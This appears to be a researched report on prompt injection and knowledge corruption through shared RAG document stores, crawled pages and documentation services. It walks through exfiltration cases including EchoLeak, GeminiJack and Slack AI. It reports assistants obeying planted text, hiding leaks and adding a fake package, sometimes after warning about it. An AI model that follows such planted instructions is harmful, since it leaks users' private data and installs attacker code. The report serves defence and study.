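# Persistent Prompt Injection Through Shared Document Stores and Scraped Knowledge Bases

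## How one document in a shared store reaches many users

Persistent prompt injection through a shared document store is an attack on AI assistants that look things up before they answer. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns from a fixed body of text that does not include one company's travel policy or last week's price list. Companies therefore connect the model to a store of documents, and software fetches the relevant passages whenever someone asks a question. The store is a shared corpus if several people or systems can add to it and the assistant uses it to answer many users. Anyone who can add to it can influence the answers that everyone else receives. A document added for that purpose is a planted document. It may contain an instruction that the model follows or a false statement that the model repeats.

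Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the underlying design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and had a model answer questions using the passages that best matched each question. They also showed that replacing the document store with a newer one updates what the system knows without retraining. For the same reason, an attacker who changes the store can change the system's answers without altering the model.

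### From upload to answer

A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees and a help assistant that answers questions about expenses, equipment and leave. The assistant's documents come from an upload portal, used by employees and suppliers' account managers, and from a crawler that copies web pages every night from a list of sites, including the suppliers' support sites. One Monday, a hotel-booking supplier uploads a twelve-page PDF about reserving and paying for rooms.

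The file now goes through ingestion, the steps that turn an uploaded or scraped file into searchable passages. Software extracts the text from the PDF, discards most of the layout and splits the text into perhaps thirty passages. Another program converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An index stores the passages with their embeddings. The assistant's search no longer treats the PDF as one document. It ranks each passage separately, alongside passages from the finance department's handbook and whatever the crawler collected overnight. Telling these passages apart later depends on provenance, a record of who supplied a document, when, by what route, and what later material derives from it.

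On Tuesday an employee asks how to claim back a hotel bill. The software computes an embedding for the question too and scores the passages against it. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a text T for a question Q is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where f_Q and f_T are the programs that embed questions and texts (one program can do both) and Sim is a measure of closeness between two lists of numbers, such as their dot product. The software keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k, and drops the rest. Lewis and colleagues used a k of 5 or 10 in training; suppose the company uses 5. A passage that ranks sixth then has no effect on this answer at all.

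In the last step before the model writes anything, software joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the five passages and the employee's question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this assembly as the fourth of six stages between an outside source and the delivered answer, and the employee sees only the last stage.

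### One stream of text

The model receives the assembled prompt as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *CleanBase* (2026), a paper on detecting planted documents, describes a system under attack as combining the question, the planted documents and any legitimate ones in one prompt. A sentence from the supplier's PDF reaches the model in the same form as a sentence from the operator, and the model has to infer from context which one it should follow.

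Chat models use markers to label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but these markers are themselves tokens. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records how much they differ between model families, since each family's training template sets its own. The markers work to the extent that the model learned in training to treat text according to its label, and this learned behaviour can fail. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested whether the markers act as secure containers and found that a marker's influence vanished as the model processed the text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters, role labels and written warnings useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary.

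NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older software flaw in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Database programmers developed defenses against SQL injection decades ago, and processor makers added a way to mark regions of memory as non-executable. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, point out that language models have no equivalent. In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, they told a simulated email assistant never to act on requests inside emails, then asked it for a summary. One of the emails, a friendly note about a team-building event, included a request for confirmation, and the assistant sent one.

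The same paper measures separation by comparing what a model does when a sentence is in the instruction part of the prompt with what it does when the same sentence is in the data part. A model that simply joins the two parts behaves the same way both times and scores zero. No model that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation. This finding explains where the weakness comes from, but the models date from 2024, so it is poor evidence about today's best systems.

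### Instructions and false statements

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, first described indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than a model's user or operator places instructions in content the model will read. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on applications they had built around GPT-4. These were individual examples, and their own applications ran on prepared content, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

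The test set of Zverev and colleagues contains a harmless example. A model is told to judge the mood of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, but the paragraph ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. Gemma-7B correctly replied only that the paragraph was negative. Phi-3 gave the same judgment and added that a group of crows is a "murder", answering a question that was in the data and not part of its task.

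Knowledge corruption adds false statements to a store, without any instruction, so that the model repeats them as fact. In an example from Zou and colleagues, someone asks an assistant who the CEO of OpenAI is, and the assistant answers Tim Cook because of a text in its store. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which studies attacks of this type, distinguishes them from prompt injection because they consist of declarative misinformation.

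The distinction between injected instructions and false statements matters for defence. A filter can look for sentences that give the model orders, but a false sentence about a chief executive looks much like a true one. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would repeat the false sentence, because it would be using the document as a source of information, as its designers intended. Where the assistant can run searches, send emails or show links, an injected instruction can also cause exfiltration, in which the assistant sends private data to the attacker. Greshake and colleagues had a chatbot coax a test user into giving a name so that an attacker could collect it.

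Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted document has to meet. The retrieval condition is that it must rank among the top k results for the targeted question. With k at 5, a single planted passage must outscore the fifth-best honest one. How hard this is depends on corpus competition, meaning how closely the honest documents already match the question. If the finance handbook has five good passages on hotel bills, the supplier's text must match the question better than the weakest of them. If nobody in the company has written about hotel bills, almost any text on the subject will be retrieved. The generation condition is that the model, after reading the planted document, does or says what the attacker wants. A document can fail by matching the question closely but leaving the answer unchanged, or by being persuasive about a subject nobody asks about.

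Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions or trials in which the attacker gets the intended result. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) counts a question only if the system did not already give the attacker's intended answer when using the clean corpus. One planted document was meant to make the system answer "Yes" to any question. Across 11 models and 11 datasets, the rate was often close to 1. The models were all open, with up to 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial systems would need separate testing.

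### The corpus is not the training data

"Data poisoning" commonly refers to two different attacks, which NIST separates by what the attacker controls. An attacker with control over training data inserts or alters examples that a developer uses to train a model, which changes the model's learned parameters. An attacker with control over resources alters documents or web pages that a finished system reads while it runs. According to *ToxicRAG*, this can affect answers without any retraining.

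Whether a malicious document enters a company's search index or a model's training data affects how fast the attack works and how hard it is to undo. A supplier's PDF containing an injected prompt can influence answers as soon as it is indexed. A document aimed at training data has no effect until a developer collects it and trains a model on it, though it could then affect every product built on that model. Zou and colleagues add that tampering with a model is difficult when the company gets it ready-made from a large firm such as Meta or Google, while an insider, or anyone who can edit the pages the document store copies, can alter the store's contents. An operator can delete a file from an index, but NIST says that developers must retrain a model, from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, to remove the influence of particular records exactly.

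### What sharing and storage add

Someone who types an injection into a chatbot affects their own session. NIST observes that in an indirect injection, a third party mounts the attack and the user often suffers the harm. A shared corpus separates the attacker from the user even further, because the contributor may never use the assistant. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) studies a help chatbot much like the one above, whose store takes in product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages. The attacker in the study has no special access and writes to the store through those channels. Checks on what users type don't catch this attack, because the employee with the hotel bill has typed nothing suspicious.

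The planted passage can sit in the index for weeks until somebody asks about hotels, and by then the upload is one old line in a log. Greshake and colleagues showed a small version of this in an assistant with a simple memory. The assistant stored part of an injected instruction, behaved normally after a reset, and went back to speaking in a pirate accent when the user asked it to read its notes. In a shared corpus, the document stays in place without the model having to save it, and it is available to every user.

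It also works more than once. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on questions that the attacker knows in advance from attacks with a wider target, such as all future questions about some subject. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 have the wider kind of target, a count that includes attempts to extract unknown records. Only 2 of the 56 defence papers do. For the wider attacks, a rough formula gives the exposure:

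affected answers = users × questions per user per day × share of questions on the topic × chance of retrieval × days in the corpus

As an example with invented figures, suppose each of the 2,000 employees asks 5 questions a day, 1% of the questions are about hotel bills, the planted passage makes the top-k for 80% of those, and someone removes it after 30 days.

2,000 × 5 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 2,400

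Here, "affected" means that the model had the planted passage in its prompt. If the model follows the passage half the time, 1,200 answers come out as the attacker intended. Spread evenly at random, 2,400 exposures would reach roughly 1,400 of the 2,000 employees at least once, although in a real company a few frequent travellers would account for many of them. Because the factors multiply, finding the file after 3 days cuts the number of exposures to 240, and so does lowering the chance of retrieval from 80% to 8%. A popular subject brings the attacker more questions, but it has probably also attracted more legitimate documents, which lower the chance that the planted one is retrieved.

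There are three main views on what to do. The first is to control the corpus, since Xu and colleagues argue that a better-behaved model does not by itself stop people from poisoning the store. The second is to change the model so that it treats documents as data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) aims to do this, on the view that the root cause of prompt injection is the lack of separation between instructions and data. The third is to assume that some planted document will get through and to limit its effects. This matches the advice NIST reports for prompt injection generally, which is to design systems as if the model will produce malicious output. The danger may be smaller than laboratory figures suggest, since *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks worked only where the usual document preprocessing was not a factor, but it also presents an attack meant to survive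 that preprocessing.

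## Ways in through upload portals and shared workspaces

The hotel supplier's PDF got into the company's index because the supplier had an upload account. Organisations give people this kind of write access for reasons unrelated to an assistant. Staff need a shared drive, customers need somewhere to report a fault, and applicants need somewhere to send a CV. Once an organisation connects an assistant to those stores, all of these people contribute to a shared corpus.

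### Who holds write access

Practice varies, and a careful operator may do more than the typical checks listed here.

| Contributor | How they can write | What the operator usually checks | What enters the index on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Shared drive, wiki, chat | Login, and which folders the person may edit | That the content is true, and that this person has any business stating it |
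| Contractors | Temporary account | The contract and its end date | Documents that stay in the store after the account closes |
| Customers filing tickets | Support form or address | Spam, perhaps an order number | The customer's wording, stored beside the company's own answers |
| Applicants and suppliers | Public form or portal | File type, size, malware | Every passage in a file that opens cleanly |
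| Outsiders who share a file or send an invitation | Any email or file-sharing account | Spam, malware, forged senders | An item the recipient may never have opened |
| Thieves of an account | Somebody else's login | Password, second factor, sometimes location | The real owner's name as author |

Most of these checks concern who the person is or whether the file is safe as software. A malware scanner looks for code that would attack a computer, but a planted document can consist entirely of prose. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant. It assumes that the victim's company has ordinary email security and that the attacker's message gets past it because it is only text.

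Public forms are the most open route, since an attacker needs no account. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison describes a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent product. Malicious instructions came in through a web form for sales enquiries and took effect when a Salesforce user asked the agent about the enquiry.

Staff have more access than anyone else in the table, but they risk losing their jobs, and their uploads carry their names. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConfusedPilot* that vendors of these assistants have concentrated on attackers outside the company and neglected employees. An attack through a stolen account is harder to investigate than one by an outsider or an employee, because the provenance record looks complete but names the wrong person.

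### What a reader sees and what the model receives

An employee who reviewed the supplier's PDF before approving it would see twelve pages about hotel rooms. Extraction software reads the underlying file rather than the displayed page. PDFs, web pages and office documents store characters with instructions for how, where and whether to display them. Extraction tends to keep the characters and drop the instructions, so text that no reader would notice can end up in a passage with nothing to distinguish it from the visible text.

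Much of the text that software extracts from a file but a reader doesn't normally see is legitimate, such as speaker notes in slides, hidden columns in spreadsheets, and image descriptions for blind readers. Extraction can also miss text that a person can see, such as a paragraph inside a scanned image. An attacker can use this mismatch to show a human reviewer one text and the model another in the same file. People have already tried this with court filings, résumés and preprints.

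*Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, by the security firm PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's project-tracking and documentation software. A user uploads what looks like a guide to managing a backlog of work and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Hidden text in the guide leads Rovo to send tickets and internal documents to the attacker's website. PromptArmor lists support tickets from outsiders as another way to deliver the hidden text.

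A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers' email contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and send them to an outside address.

Operators could expose concealed passages by showing reviewers the extracted text instead of the original page, but an attacker does not always need to conceal anything. The EchoLeak email read like a normal business request to its human recipient, and the planted reports in *ConfusedPilot* had their instructions in plain view. Often there is no reviewer either, since nobody approves an incoming email or calendar invitation before the assistant can search it.

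### Slack AI and ConfusedPilot: attackers with an account

Slack AI answers questions using a company's chat messages. Willison (2024) explains in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* that it searched the public and private messages available to the user, as well as uploaded documents. ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* reports that the feature handled only messages until 14 August 2024, less than a week before the vulnerability was disclosed.

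PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who can post in a public channel but cannot read a private channel where a user has stored an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another). The attacker's public message leads Slack AI to include a link in its answer to the user. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server as part of the web address.

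The attack put colleagues in the same Slack workspace at risk. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes the attacker as an insider, who could also use the assistant to show phishing links to people in channels the attacker had not joined. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published. The attack worked only if someone clicked a link, so it is weaker than the later cases.

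RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which at the time answered employees' questions from files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. In their scenario, the attacker is Eve, a saleswoman at a fictional clothing company. In a genuine report, her manager puts fleece jacket sales in one region at $11.1 million, up 65% on the previous quarter, and recommends expansion. Eve shares a fake report in the same format that puts sales at $1.1 million, down 65%, and includes a plan to close the operation. A sales director then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

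The attack failed when Eve's report contained only the false figures. Copilot described and linked to both reports, so the director would have seen the contradiction and Eve's name. Eve then added a sentence claiming priority over all other documents, and Copilot answered from the fake report alone. Another added sentence made it leave out the citation. A third addition, which labelled the material confidential, made Copilot refuse to discuss the sales figures, so the director couldn't get the genuine ones either.

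In this example, the false statement displaced an honest document in the same prompt only when accompanied by an instruction. One staged conversation can't show how often that happens, and Copilot has changed a good deal since 2024. The researchers also measured a delay before a planted report took effect, which grew with the number of related documents. Copilot kept using a deleted report for a while because it answered from a stored copy.

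Anyone whose questions retrieved Eve's report could have received her figures. Microsoft's response is harder to determine than Slack's because *ConfusedPilot* describes a class of weaknesses rather than a single bug. The researchers themselves propose better content validation, stricter access control and better management of stored copies.

### EchoLeak: one email from outside

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Copilot that let outsiders obtain internal data without an account. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email an employee and receive the data once the employee asked Copilot a work question. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

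Reddy and Gujral, whose case study relies on Aim's report, describe an attack that got past several safeguards. The email's wording evaded a classifier that Microsoft had trained to spot injected instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email alongside internal material and wrote an answer that included an image whose address contained the stolen data. A filter that should have removed outside links missed the image's address. The employee's software then sent the data out by automatically loading the image through a Microsoft service that its security policy allowed. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, which left the employee little to notice beyond a broken image.

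Anyone with Copilot in their mailbox could have been a target, and the attacker could reach anything that person was allowed to read. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

Aim reported the problem privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the problem publicly on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that the patches reportedly let customers keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. They call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that it worked against a product on sale. Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer.

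A shared document can affect the answers many people receive, whereas an email to one employee affects only that employee's answers because it enters their mailbox.

### GeminiJack: a shared document and an ordinary search

Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, can search an organisation's Gmail, calendars, documents and other sources together. An administrator chooses the sources in advance, and the assistant can then use them to answer any user's questions. The security firm Noma found that text in any of those sources could take control of a search, and named the flaw GeminiJack. Vertex AI Search, a Google product for building search tools, had the same flaw.

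Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's account of the attack. An outsider writes a normal-looking document, calendar event or email containing instructions and shares it with someone in the organisation. An employee later searches for something routine, such as fourth-quarter budget plans. Gemini retrieves the planted document because it matches the topic. It then follows the instructions, searching the connected sources for sensitive terms and placing the results in the address of an image. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, the data goes to the attacker in what looks like an ordinary web request.

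SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes Noma's claim that "any employee" could set off the attack with a standard search after an outsider had shared a document without triggering a notification. The article reports that the employee still got the information they had asked for and never had to look at the planted item.

The number of people one document could reach depends on who could read it. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes an attacker who sends the item to a particular victim, which is similar to EchoLeak. Noma's phrase "any employee" fits a document that the whole company can open. In that case, the planted document can affect each employee who asks about budgets, and the attacker does not need to know their names.

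Noma's video of the attack shows information leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment after a search, which is good evidence that the route existed. A single demonstration is much weaker evidence for Noma's claim that one injection could extract years of email and entire document collections, particularly since Noma sells protection against such attacks.

Most press accounts say Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, but SecurityWeek says May. Paganini gives the date as 05/06/25, which Americans would read as 6 May and Europeans as 5 June, and this ambiguity probably explains the discrepancy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* says that Google acknowledged the report in August and that Noma published on 8 December. SC Media puts the fix no later than November.

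Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the findings accurately and said it had mitigated the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google completely separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise and changed how both products interact with their retrieval and indexing systems. Noma's post says the fix addressed the core confusion between instructions and content, but Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed how the fix works. Noma can confirm that its own attack stopped working, but it has little basis for saying that the underlying cause was fixed.

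Google's later statements are more modest. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for the company's security team that indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then set aside. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, which covers Gemini's ability to carry out multi-step tasks, describes classifiers that scan files and emails before they reach the part of the system that plans actions. Google also sets fixed rules on which web addresses Gemini may open, on the grounds that no detector catches every attempt.

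### Demonstrations, known victims and later flaws

All four cases were researchers' demonstrations, and none has a publicly known victim. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, contains two conflicting assessments of GeminiJack. One classes the flaw as a hazard that Google fixed before any harm occurred, and the other says it was exploited to cause direct harm. The second assessment seems to describe a demonstration as a real theft.

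The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because these attacks leave little for a victim to find. When PromptArmor's test user reopened the Rovo conversation, it showed the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the leak. ShadowLeak sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have had no record of the transfer on its own network. Microsoft and Google can inspect their own logs, so a vendor's statement is better evidence than a lack of customer reports.

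The team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks of the same type on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026, under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that each began with an email and that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to stop them. One attack sent data out through an image that the Bing search service fetched, another through documents that Copilot generated, and the third through the closed environment in which Copilot runs code. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

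Microsoft patched one of the three in September and two in November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in saying so, but the facts support a narrower claim. About eighteen months after Microsoft's first fix, an email could still direct Copilot, and Copilot's newer abilities had created more ways for data to leak. Atlassian had not fixed Rovo when PromptArmor published its findings, more than two months after reporting the problem.

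### Why read permissions do not help

Companies control who may open which file, and a well-built assistant retrieves only what the person asking is allowed to read. These attacks leak data even though those controls work correctly.

Write R(u) for the set of documents that user u may read, a for the attacker and d for the planted document. When u asks a question, the software checks two things:

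- d is in R(u), which is true, because the attacker shared d with u or with everyone.
- The private file p is in R(u), which is also true, because p belongs to u's own work.

Both texts may therefore enter the prompt. The attacker should not see p because it is not in R(a), but the software never checks this, since the attacker isn't the person asking. For every user u whose question retrieves d, everything in R(u) but outside R(a) is at risk.

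In the hypothetical company, the supplier can see almost nothing beyond its own uploads. When a payroll clerk asks the assistant about a hotel bill, it retrieves the supplier's PDF. The clerk is entitled to read salary files, so the assistant may also fetch those if the PDF contains instructions to do so. If the assistant can also load an image or open a web address, it can send the salary data outside the company, even though nobody opened a file they weren't allowed to open.

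RoyChowdhury and colleagues classify this as a "confused deputy" problem, an old term in computer security for cases where someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. In *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI*, PromptArmor notes that earlier leaks through Slack, from Disney, Uber and other companies, required somebody with access to the material. When the assistant acts as the deputy, the attacker no longer needs access to the private channel.

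Permissions also lead companies to focus on the wrong documents. For planted documents, a travel guide that everyone may read is a greater danger than a salary file, because it has a larger audience. A company concerned only with the wrong person reading something will guard its salary files closely and worry little about the guide. Read permissions don't help if the guide contains only a false statement, such as a wrong deadline for claims, because no secret is involved.

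Access permissions limit the damage. A document that ten people can read affects at most ten people's answers, and an assistant working for a junior employee can leak only what that employee is allowed to see. An operator could go further and keep each person's uploads out of everyone else's searches, but then a supplier's genuine instructions for booking a room would not reach the staff who need them.

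## Ways in through scraped pages and outside suppliers

The hypothetical company vets its suppliers before giving them upload accounts, but its nightly crawler also brings in text from people the company has never dealt with. These people have no contract with the company and no account it could revoke. Anyone who can change a page on the crawler's list, or a page that supplies content to one of those pages, can add text to the shared corpus.

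### From a web page to an internal document

Suppose someone in the travel team reads a few articles on the hotel supplier's support site, then adds the site's address to the crawler's source list. The crawler then follows links within the site and copies whatever it finds, including pages that did not exist when the employee looked. Because the company wants current prices and booking rules, the crawler replaces old copies with new ones each night, and nobody approves the new copies.

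One of the support articles explains how to cancel a room and is open to comments. A visitor falsely comments that corporate guests can cancel free of charge until midnight on the day of arrival. A browser shows the comment in a grey box below the article, with a username and date. Extraction software discards the box, and sometimes the username and date, so the comment can look like part of the article. The supplier's rule and the visitor's version may even end up in the same passage, with a single embedding.

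Many indexes store the web address with each passage, but the address identifies the site, not the commenter. The software that assembles the prompt may also leave the address out. If the software includes it, the employee gets a false answer with a link to the supplier's help page, which makes the answer look confirmed. Operators can set the extraction software to keep only the main article, which removes most comments on a tidy support site. This doesn't help with an open wiki or a forum, where visitors' contributions are the main text.

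Research on this stage covers attacks far more than defences. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 of the 64 attack papers deal mainly with the corpus before any search takes place, compared with only 4 of the 56 defence papers. These counts don't measure how dangerous the attacks are, but an operator looking for tested ways to screen a crawl will find few.

### Pages that change after approval

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on model training datasets called split-view poisoning. Large image datasets often consist only of web addresses and captions, because the maintainers can't afford to store the pictures or have no right to redistribute them. Each user downloads the pictures, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. An attacker who changes what an address serves in the meantime can give the user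 something the maintainers never saw.

Attackers can cheaply replace scraped content by buying expired domains. When the lease on a domain name lapses, anyone can buy the name and serve new content from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each. Compiling COYO-700M took nearly a year, so some of its domains had expired by the time it was released. On release day, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

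The researchers bought some of these domains and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified their target image 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this kind of attack, and found only a domain trader serving advertisements.

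Their remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes the hashes, and the downloading program discards any file that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. This problem would be worse for the company's crawler, because its purpose is to collect updates. A hash can alert the company if the supplier's page changes after somebody has read it, but somebody then has to read the page again.

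On Wikipedia, by contrast, an attacker can't keep control of a page, because editors often undo vandalism within minutes. But many datasets come from copies of the whole encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at intervals. Lewis and colleagues built their document store from one of these copies. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying went through articles in a fixed order on a published schedule, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article. An edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the copy even if an editor removes it from the live page ten minutes later.

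A badly timed edit fails in one of two ways. Editors may revert it before the copy, or it may come after the copy. In simplified notation, the paper's estimate is

share of articles altered = average over articles of (1 − r) × b

where r is the probability that editors revert the edit before the copy, and b is 1 if the edit is early enough and 0 if it is too late. Editing earlier makes it more likely that b is 1 but also raises r. At the best compromise, the result was 0.065, so an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. Of the 35 other language editions the researchers examined, 22 were easier to alter.

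Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure from records of past edits and made no edits themselves. They expect that limits on editing speed and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below it. The figure is more useful as a measure of how much the predictable schedule could help an attacker than as a forecast.

A company's own crawler can give an attacker the same advantage. Suppose a false edit survives for w hours on a live page, and the crawler visits every T hours, where T is longer than w. An attacker who edits at a random moment has a w/T chance of getting the edit into the index, where it would stay for T hours.

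expected time in the corpus = (w / T) × T = w

An edit that stays on the page for half an hour therefore spends an average of half an hour in the corpus, however often the crawler visits. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the edit so that it stays in the corpus for the full interval between crawls, which is 24 hours for a nightly crawl and about 720 hours for a monthly one. Crawling at unpredictable times removes most of that advantage, but it doesn't help against an attacker who buys an expired domain and can leave the false text up for months.

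Some of the weaknesses the 2023 paper described have since shrunk. Maintainers of six of the ten datasets now publish hashes, and the researchers added a hash check to the most widely used downloading program, but three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the paper proposes copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors' corrections can be included. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the revised paper still describes the fixed order as current. The estimate uses edits from 2021 and 2022, so it can't show how exposed Wikipedia's copies are in late 2026.

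The same page may enter both a corpus and a training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents could implant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

### A chain of suppliers

The company's source list shows only the last organisation to publish a text. Suppose a hotel group runs a forum where guests answer each other's questions. The booking supplier republishes popular answers on its support site, which the company crawls. A guest posts that business travellers should email their tax refund claims, with a copy of the payment card, to an address the guest controls.

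| Who handles the text | What they can see | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | The guest's account and other posts | Whether the refund address is genuine |
| Booking supplier | That the answer comes from a guest forum | Whether the hotel group stands behind it |
| Company running the crawler | A new page under the supplier's name | Whether the page gives payment details that nobody has confirmed |
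| Employee | An answer, perhaps with a link to the supplier | Whether the supplier confirms the address by phone |

The hotel group could have caught this most easily because it knows its own refund address. The supplier was the last to see that a guest had written the answer. Once the supplier publishes the text as an ordinary help article, the company can't tell it from the supplier's own writing, but it could still hold back any new page that contains payment details.

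A longer chain stops more false answers only if the added parties do their own checks. If the hotel group, the supplier and the company each independently catch half of all false answers, 12.5% get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But the supplier may republish the forum's answers because it trusts the hotel group's moderators, and the company may index the site because it trusts the supplier. Then only the moderators check the answers, and 50% of the false ones get through.

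A dataset that a company buys or downloads as a single file can hide a chain of earlier sources. A matching hash shows that the buyer received what the vendor released, but the vendor may have scraped the contents from anywhere. Datasets also draw on other datasets. Carlini and colleagues note that people rarely download the largest image collections whole, and that smaller datasets such as LAION-Aesthetics take almost all their images from those collections.

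A connector is a program that keeps copying material from another service into the index. An administrator approves the connection once, and from then on everyone who can write to that service can also write to the corpus, including people who get access after the approval. If the booking supplier later lets hotels edit their own catalogue entries, the company gains thousands of contributors without changing any of its own settings.

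### Documentation for coding assistants

Software changes faster than AI companies retrain their models, so programmers connect coding assistants to services that supply current documentation. Planted text is especially dangerous here because documentation lists packages to install. A package is a component that somebody else wrote, and installing one can run its author's code on the programmer's computer.

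Context7, a documentation service from Upstash, has had more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Noma, which also discovered GeminiJack, found that the service passed custom instructions to AI assistants without filtering them. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the US government's entry on the flaw, describes how an assistant making a routine documentation request could send out stored passwords and delete files. Upstash published a fix in February 2026.

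Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 prompt injection via custom AI instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. In its detailed scores, VulnCheck rates the harm as none for Context7 itself and high for the systems connected to it, so a supplier in that position could inspect its own servers and find nothing wrong.

A test of Context Hub, an open-source service introduced by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, traced planted documentation into finished software. Contributors submit documents, maintainers approve them, and assistants fetch them on request. In LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, the developer Mickey Shmueli reports finding no identity check on contributors, no screening of content and no integrity check on delivery. The maintainers were best placed to catch a planted document, but Shmueli said in a report by The Register,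 summarised by SC Media, that their review process seemed to put the volume of documentation ahead of security, though he couldn't be sure what happened internally.

Shmueli wrote two guides to payment and banking services. In each, he recommended a package that didn't exist and told the assistant to list it in the project's standing instructions. In March 2026, he gave the guides to three of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each model 80 times.

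| Model | Added the fake package to the program | Added it to the project's standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Sonnet sometimes warned about the package but added it anyway. Changes to the standing instructions may do more lasting damage, because other programmers and assistants on the project read them later. Deleting the guide from Context Hub would not undo those changes.

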